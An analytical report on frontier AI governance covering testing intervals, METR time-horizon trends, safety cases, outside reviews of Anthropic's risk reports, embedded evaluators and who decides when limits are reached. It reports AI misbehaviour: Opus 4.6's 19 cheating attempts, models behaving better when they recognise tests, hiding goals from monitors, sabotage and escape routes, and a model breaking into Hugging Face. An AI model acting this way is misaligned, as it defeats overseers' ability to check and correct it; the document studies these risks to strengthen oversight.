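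In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy said more bluntly that the tests had significantly understated what the models could do. But the employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. This distance, rather than a calculated margin, protected the public in 2024. Anthropic could no longer count on that distance by May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

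Whether the old margin was large enough also depended on the pace of progress. In the example from Anthropic's current policy, effective computation grows ninefold in a normal year. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts nearly ten months, which is longer than the six-month interval. At double that pace, it runs out after about five months. The margin lasts the full interval only if progress is no faster than about 1.6 times the normal pace.

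In November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The comparison is rough because METR measured scores on well-defined tasks, not effective computation. But it suggests that a six-month interval that fitted within the margin in 2024 probably would no longer have fitted in late 2026.

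Anthropic's July 2026 policy replaces this arrangement by requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, and extra analyses for some models in between. Neither its reporting rules nor its recommendations for the industry include a numerical margin.

### How much can change in six months

Time horizons offer another way to estimate what a testing interval costs. If the horizon of the best models doubles every T months, then over an interval of t months it grows by a factor of

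$$2^{t/T}$$

Estimates of the doubling time T have fallen. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*. In January 2026, METR's revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024 (METR, 2026). In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the plot as showing a doubling every four months.

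| Doubling time | Source | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 4 months | Newsroom America | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold |

If the best model has a horizon of 12 hours at one test, the best model six months later would have one of about 22 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 50 hours at the fastest. Anthropic's three-day delay mattered far less than doubling the interval, since the delay allowed only about 2% more growth even at the fastest rate.

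These figures describe growth across successive models. A developer that tests on a fixed schedule and puts new models to use between tests faces all of this growth untested. Testing every new model before anyone uses it prevents this.

The trend seems more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, some of which are guesses because no human finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which equals nearly five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. The trend itself could also be biased if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could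 not test.

Individual measurements have also become very noisy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). That range covers more than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time, so two tests six months apart might not show whether anything had changed. METR has since added much longer tasks, but its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

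### What a time horizon says about danger

A horizon of 34 hours describes how long the test tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Nearly all the tasks behind METR's trend involve software, so the trend is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic even for software. He cites differences from real work that METR itself lists: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, few require conserving a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. A real break-in differs on most of these points, since defenders respond and one careless step can expose the attacker. A model's horizon may therefore overstate what it could do against a well-defended target.

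Multiplying an AI model's time horizon by the same factor can take different gains in ability, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of "ten times the current horizon" could leave less room for growth in ability at some horizons than at others.

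Data from real work point to shorter horizons. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He adds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

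Naam has a good case about the level, but OpenAI's figures still show fast growth at lower success rates. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A hacker who can try again after each failure may accept 35%, but a company that wants to hand over its research to AI needs far more reliability.

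### Gains after training

Developers can also improve a model cheaply after its main training run, through fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and software that organises its work. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they reviewed improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. On that estimate, one such technique could use up most of a sixfold margin without showing up in a count of training computation.

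In 2024 Anthropic changed its rule to account separately for improvements made after training. It would run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, not counting those improvements, or after six months' worth of them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether either threshold had been reached, which is weaker than promising a full assessment at least every six months.

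The 2023 estimate covers techniques that developers now use routinely, so it doesn't show how much today's models have left to gain. The experimental scaffold that more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on one test in February 2026 suggests that the gains have continued. But some gains are no longer cheap. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding successful answers, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation.

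METR's study of Anthropic found no such slowdown by October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast. A margin based only on the size of training runs would not have accounted for this acceleration. A margin based on effective computation would in principle account for it, but developers have to estimate the efficiency of new algorithms partly from how well the resulting models perform, which is what the margin was supposed to predict.

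### Predicting the next model

If a developer could forecast a model's abilities before training it, the safeguards could be ready on time. Forecasts from past trends take little work and can use evidence from many models, but they can quickly prove wrong, as Cotra (2026) shows in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. In March she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, although she did not take the exact estimate literally. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 12 hours in February, it would reach around 70 hours by December.

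A forecast used for safety should therefore rely on the upper end of its range, and even that may be too low. Cotra had raised her central estimate in case progress had sped up. Forecasting also works poorly for abilities that no earlier model had, since there is no trend to extend.

### Setting the alarm early enough

Early-warning tests put the alarm below the dangerous level, so that the developer has time to respond. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work this way. How far below depends on the testing interval, the time needed to install safeguards and the speed of progress. If danger begins at a horizon of H, tests take place every t months and safeguards take d months to install, the alarm should go off at

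$$\frac{H}{2^{(t+d)/T}}$$

As an illustration, say that danger begins at 40 hours and safeguards take two months to install.

| Doubling time | Alarm with tests every six months | Alarm with tests every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 months | 10 hours | 17 hours |
| 89 days | 6 hours | 12 hours |

Measurement errors require a further margin. If a test could understate the horizon by a factor of 2.3, the 10-hour alarm has to drop to about 4 hours, a level Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed in 2025. With such an early alarm, the developer either has to pay for safeguards long before it needs them or learns to ignore alarms.

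An alarm also has to measure the right thing. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research partly for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic's current policy says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with milder duties attached, but does not set any.

### Testing more often or more thoroughly

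Testing during training can catch a dangerous ability before anyone uses the finished model. Anthropic's original rule of testing after every fourfold increase would have required such tests during long training runs. But a half-trained model may lack the fine-tuning and tools that would reveal its abilities, and thorough tests take expert time. Anthropic's reason for moving to a six-month interval therefore has some merit. If capabilities double every four months, testing every three months instead of every six shrinks the required margin by a factor of 1.7. If rushing makes the tests understate a model's abilities by more than that, the slower schedule is safer. A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by running quick automated tests throughout training and saving the thorough ones for models that do unexpectedly well.

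Testers can also use stronger elicitation than users have, such as better scaffolds and more computation per answer. If testers can elicit today what attackers will be able to elicit in four months, the test result has a four-month margin. Testers can't use techniques that nobody has invented yet, so this margin protects better against the spread of known methods than against new ones.

Capability tests may lag behind the way a developer's own staff use a model. At OpenAI in October 2026, the median researcher's use of coding agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, about twice the September figure. A test with a budget of a few hundred dollars per task could understate what the heaviest users inside the company already get from the same model.

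### Limits that tighten automatically

A rule can also shorten the testing interval when progress speeds up, which a fixed six-month schedule cannot do. Anthropic's rule did this by triggering tests after a fourfold increase in effective computation. In the company's example of normal progress, that increase takes about seven and a half months. At double the pace, it takes less than four months. The same approach works with any measure of ability. To keep the measure from more than doubling between tests, a developer would test once per doubling time, which is every seven months on METR's original estimate and every 89 days on its fastest.

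A regulator could also make each clearance expire. If a developer had to renew its permission to use a model after three months, a late test would cost the developer money instead of exposing the public to an unmeasured risk. But a company facing a deadline might run a quick test that finds nothing. Automatic rules also depend on someone correctly measuring how fast capabilities grow. A compute ceiling that falls on a fixed schedule can still loosen in effect if that estimate is too low.

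A developer near a threshold seems better served by an alarm level tied to the latest doubling time and a clearance that expires than by a forecast alone. The next test corrects a wrong forecast, and the clearance lapses if that test is late. Neither measure helps if the company is already using the model internally when the test begins.

### Use before release

A limit that applies only at public release would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A company's employees may use a model with fewer restrictions than customers face, and agents running inside the company may have access to its code and computers.

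This gap matters most for AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that all three were better than any model the public had seen. Employees who used the most capable one said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls and one person's productivity doesn't show how fast the whole company is moving.

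Leaving out internal models can also hide how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. But Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from public models alone could plausibly reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and he thinks the newer results rule this out.

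Some rules already apply before release. The EU code covers development, and OpenAI's November 2026 safeguards include research and internal use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly. At METR's fastest doubling time, the frontier horizon grows by about a quarter in 30 days. The larger weakness is that the 30 days start when the company reaches its conclusion, not when employees start using the model. Anthropic's newer 14-day wait before a model may help improve later ones is better timed, because it delays the use itself. But 14 days leaves little time for thorough tests, and Anthropic once found even testing every three months rushed.

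Another remedy is to assess the company instead of each model. METR proposed this in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) as a way to estimate the risk of losing control of AI systems at each developer and across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR assessed whether agents inside an AI company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm there. Such a review can cover a model that never goes on sale, as well as the access and monitoring around it.

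Even periodic reviews of the whole company can be too infrequent. Rodriguez points out that as model generations come faster, developers have less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic finished training three internal models in about four months, so a developer that reviewed its internal models only every six months could be reviewing a model that had already helped train several successors.

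## Safety cases and outside review

A safety case explains how the evidence from tests and company reviews shows that a system's risk is below the limit. It sets out a claim, the reasons for believing it and the evidence for each reason. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique by University of York researchers of the use of safety cases in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) brought the idea to advanced AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

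### One safety case taken apart

Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 has the structure of a safety case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checks it claim by claim.

| Part of the argument | What Anthropic claimed | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Agreed |
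| Claim 1 | Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Mostly agreed |
| Claim 2 | Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agreed |
| Claim 3 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain |
| Claim 4 | Its limits in hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Agreed |
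| Eight routes to catastrophe | Each adds little risk | Agreed on five, mostly agreed on three |

The eight routes include planting flaws in code, escaping from the company's control and poisoning the data that will train later models. Anthropic's evidence came from simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of its use and tests by outsiders. The argument also depends on assumptions about how people use the model. Before Anthropic applied the argument to later models, METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, since such a developer's safeguards might be less thorough than Anthropic's.

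METR's two main doubts were that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave better in them, and that it sometimes misbehaved in ways Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR found 19 attempts at cheating, compared with five for its predecessor, though METR had searched for cheating differently each time. METR also thought that Anthropic had very little evidence, beyond its small staff survey, for an upper limit on what the model could do alone.

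METR agreed with the top claim anyway, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This record is useful evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about catastrophes. Even if the yearly risk of a catastrophe were 10%, the chance of getting through a month without one would be about 99%. A company deciding whether to release a model also can't use this kind of evidence, because the public hasn't used the model yet.

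### A worked case for cyberattacks

Suppose a limit says that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 per year to the probability of a cyberattack that does over $10 billion in damage. If the model is weak, its developer can argue from inability:

1. An attack on this scale requires finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems.
2. Any model that could significantly help with this would pass a certain set of easier exercises.
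3. The model fails the exercises.
4. The testers drew out its best performance, and it did not hold back.
5. No tool or technique that users could add before the next test would close the gap.

Only the third claim is a test result. The other four explain why that result matters, and they need their own evidence, such as records of past attacks and trials of better scaffolds. If all five hold, the case covers customers, employees and thieves. The developer doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are, because a model that can't help them adds no risk.

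Suppose a successor passes the exercises, as Opus 4.6 did when it saturated Anthropic's cyberattack tests. The third claim is then false, so the argument from inability fails and the developer has to argue from safeguards. The developer must first estimate the risk without safeguards, including the number of attackers and how much the model helps each one. In this invented case, that risk is 1 in 100 per year, so the safeguards must remove at least 99% of it to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

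| Route | Risk without safeguards (per 10,000) | Share removed | Residual risk (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the public product | 80 | 99.5% | 0.4 |
| Theft of the weights | 15 | 98% | 0.3 |
| Misuse or sabotage inside the company | 5 | 96% | 0.2 |
| Total | 100 | 99.1% | 0.9 |

The total is just below the limit, but each row needs evidence that the inability case did not need. For the public product, the developer needs long trials in which skilled attackers try to get past the filters, and records of how quickly it patches new jailbreaks. Suppose the filters let through 5% of the risk and account monitoring misses a tenth of that, leaving 0.5%. This holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. If the same trick defeats both, up to 5% gets through, and the public product alone could exceed the limit fourfold.

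The developer must also show that the safeguards cover all traffic, because a filter offers no protection in conversations where it is switched off, however well it did in trials. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap.

Filters don't help against theft either. If security removed only 90% of the risk from theft, the remaining 1.5 in 10,000 would exceed the limit even if the filters were perfect. Simulated break-ins can reveal weaknesses, but they can't easily show that a foreign intelligence service would fail to break in.

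Inside the company, the chance of catching sabotage by a model depends on how thoroughly staff monitor it. METR recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all. A company that checks a random 10% of sessions has a 90% chance of missing a single act of sabotage. If there are 20 acts, it still has a 12% chance of missing them all.

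A safety case built on safeguards can also fail suddenly when someone publishes a new jailbreak. The company should therefore list in advance the findings that would void the case, such as a method that reliably defeats the filters and that the company can't patch within two days.

### How doubts add up

Each claim in the inability case may be likely, but the chance that all five are true is lower. If claim i has probability pᵢ, then

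$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\;\le\;P(\text{all true})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

If a safety case depends on five claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is between 75% and 95%, depending on how the claims are related. If the claims are independent, it is about 77%, and for ten independent claims it is about 60%. A longer argument can therefore be less convincing than a shorter one, even if each step looks sound.

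The doubt matters because the risk may be far higher if the argument is wrong. If c is the chance that the argument is sound, r₁ the risk if it is and r₀ the risk if it isn't, the overall risk is

$$R = c\,r_1 + (1-c)\,r_0$$

In the safeguards case, the risk if the argument holds (r₁) is 0.9 in 10,000. If one false claim meant that the safeguards did nothing, the risk if the argument fails (r₀) would be 100 in 10,000. With 77% confidence in the argument, the overall risk would be about 24 in 10,000, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer would need about 99.9% confidence to stay within the limit. If a false claim raised the risk only to 2 in 10,000, 91% confidence would be enough. Limiting the damage from a false claim may therefore be more useful than gathering more evidence that the claim is true.

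Feakins and colleagues list confidence assessment among the standard features of safety cases. METR does this in words in its verdicts on the sabotage report, rating both the reasoning behind each claim and its own agreement with it. These ratings avoid false precision, but they can't show whether the overall risk is below a numerical cap.

METR could agree with Anthropic's top claim while remaining uncertain about Claim 3 because the top claim can hold even if some of the claims supporting it are false. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have dangerous goals (5%), hide them from tests (30%) and get past monitoring (10%). If these chances are independent, the combined probability is 0.15%. Even if the model were certain to hide its goals, the probability would rise only to 0.5%.

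The weak point is again the assumption that tests and monitoring fail independently, since a model that can fool the tests can probably fool the monitoring too. Errors in different pieces of evidence can also be related. Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had problems with its method, and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model's abilities but made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

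### The view from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases could help with AI but think the AI literature has left out much of what makes them work. They object mainly that most proposals justify releasing a model after the developer has built it. In aerospace, engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. An AI safety case should likewise begin before training, for example with the choice of what data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the model.

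They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template for arguing that a model is incapable of cyberattacks, the claim that it poses no risk of a new kind of attack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. The second claim in the worked case supplies this kind of reasoning. Without it, a reader can't tell why a model's failure on a set of exercises is evidence about a real attack.

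A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision the company has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of the ideal, but a company writing the case for its own product still has more reason to look for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence.

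Safety engineering offers less guidance on how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards that other industries use to derive detailed safety requirements. The top claim in their own example is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no probability attached. They note that an existential catastrophe would seem to count as infinitely severe, and suggest the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle as a way round this. But an infinite loss would justify any expense that made it less likely, so someone would still have to put a finite value on the loss or set a maximum probability.

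OpenAI accepted part of the argument about timing in September 2026, when it took the position that a safety case should come before a frontier reinforcement-learning run. There is no finished model to test at that point, so the case has to rest on forecasts, on what the training rewards, and on whether the company could detect and contain a model that misbehaved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes a similar argument about outside testing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like these.

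### When Anthropic must accept outside review

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a regular safety case is the risk report it publishes every three to six months. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining absolute risk, and say whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so people outside the team that wrote it can object.

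An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is above its threshold for automated AI research and the report is "significantly redacted". This means that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide that a report meets this description.

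The redaction condition makes some sense, since outsiders can judge a fully public report for themselves. The capability condition is harder to defend, because it exempts a heavily redacted report on a model that helps people make biological weapons if that model could not greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold, but this may not trigger a review, because the statement relied on expected future models and the review rule applies to a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold.

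Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in any case, and it must approve the reviewers. According to The Next Web's article on the August 2026 report, the Trust had not yet used this power. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The policy asks them to publish their findings, including any disagreement and their view on whether the redactions were reasonable.

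### What METR saw and where it disagreed

Anthropic has accepted more outside review than its policy requires. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on sabotage and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. For the 2026 sabotage report, METR read the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen questions. The public version had five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property, and METR did not think publishing the withheld passages would have significantly improved public understanding of the risk. Anthropic revised the report after METR's comments, enough for METR to withdraw two significant objections and six minor ones.

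METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) mainly criticises the survey of 16 employees. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could give that answer while believing there was a 40% chance, which is far from showing that the risk is very low.

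The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. One table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said it didn't. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

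METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. An outside reviewer can therefore find a safety case inadequate even when its conclusion is probably right. This matters because the next model may be more capable and its safety case just as weak.

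Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, though it let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way. Anthropic removed nothing from the review on automated research and had METR reword one minor point in the other. The veto would have mattered most if METR had disagreed with a top-level claim, but METR didn't do so in either review.

### Evaluators inside the companies

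In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have. Later that month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and who they would report to.

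Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out the pledge. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published by Anthropic on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

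Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has good reason to keep weapons information out of what SecureBio publishes, but it could do that with narrow redactions instead of a general right of approval.

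On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says it gives them "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on the assessment (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes that the evaluators get less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. On these terms he seems right, since access that depends on each project's scope is narrower than an employee's.

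Apollo's assignment is the closest to checking a safety case. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it had proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. At OpenAI, a team of six has four months to examine four of them:

- Training did not reward models for subverting the company's intentions.
- Demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour.
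- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers may learn that evidence is missing but not what it is.

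Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. By October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

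### Who chooses and pays the checkers

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to please them. Payment can add to this pressure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. This would remove one conflict of interest but leave a few small organisations to check some of the richest companies in the world.

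Illinois is set to require annual audits by law from 2028. Their value will depend on the standard auditors apply. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own published framework, vague promises could make an audit easier to pass. A yearly audit is also slow when a developer can finish training three models in about four months, as Anthropic did.

The existing arrangements check different things:

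| Check | Procedure | Reasoning | Test results | Level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's roughly yearly compliance review | Yes | No | No | No |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | In part | Yes | Some, using its own tests | By judgement |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its access | By judgement |
| Apollo's work at OpenAI | In part | Four claims | Yes, within its access | No |

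Compliance with procedures is the easiest thing to verify, but it is the weakest evidence about risk, since a developer can publish every report on time and still be wrong about its models. Checking the developer's reasoning can expose a bad argument, as METR did with the staff survey, but a reviewer who starts from that argument may overlook a danger the developer never considered. Access inside the company helps because evaluators can search the records themselves.

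Evaluators cannot directly verify that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 per year, but they can test a developer's judgement by checking its short-term predictions. A safety case could include predictions of which long tasks a model will fail, for instance, or how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find in the next three months. METR complained that the sabotage report contained few such predictions about Opus 4.6. If a developer's predictions often proved wrong, there would be less reason to trust its judgement about rarer events.

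## What happens when a limit is reached

An evaluator can report that a model exceeds its limit, but only someone with authority over the model can act on the report. Acting usually costs the developer money, so the outcome depends on who decides and what the developer promised beforehand.

### The possible responses

A developer can add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release, pause training or withdraw the model. Responses later in this list generally cost the company more, but they don't always remove more risk.

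In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model under a cap of 1 in 10,000 per year. With the planned safeguards, the yearly risk would be 3.7 in 10,000: 3 from public misuse, 0.4 from theft of the weights and 0.3 from use inside the company.

| Response | Remaining risk (per 10,000) |
|---|---|
| Release as planned | 3.7 |
| Add filters that stop half of the remaining public misuse | 2.2 |
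| Restrict access to vetted users, who account for 5% of the misuse | 0.85 |
| Delay the release | 0.7 |
| Pause training of the next model but release this one | 3.7 |
| Withdraw the model after release | 0.7, plus the effects of earlier misuse |

Restricting access is the mildest response that keeps risk within the cap. Pausing training may cost far more, and it doesn't reduce the risk from a model that already exists. A pause makes sense when the danger comes from the next model, or from what a model might do during training. Withdrawal may come too late, because attackers may already have got the help they needed, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

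### Who decides

The chief executive is the main decision-maker at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | Internal experts, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders | A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms |
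| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Who can overrule them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards | The board can reverse a decision |
| Who changes the rules | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust | The advisory group recommends changes, and leadership decides |

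Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its safety staff a veto. OpenAI's leaders can decide without waiting for the advisory group, so the group can't stop a release by delaying its advice. The person who decides whether a model is safe enough therefore also answers for the company's revenue. OpenAI's board has a clearer power to reverse an ordinary decision, while Anthropic requires advance approval to justify a risk by pointing to its competitors.

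Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to an internal governance body, and Meta's leaves it to senior decision-makers. Neither gives outsiders a vote.

The advisers' role can also change while the formal rules stay the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November the company described a new system of safety reviews at each stage of a model's life, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the advisory group "may" review the conclusions.

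Employees may be the first to notice that a company has broken its own rules. Anthropic lets them report this anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. These measures make a breach harder to hide, but they don't help if the chief executive follows the procedure and makes a bad decision.

### From a promise to pause to conditional promises

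Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for the next safety level. In October 2024 it still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards." The promise did not depend on what competitors did, although Anthropic kept the right to revise it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise in February with commitments that do depend on competitors. The July version contains three.

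| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model above its AI research threshold, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay as needed until it at least matches those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
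| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

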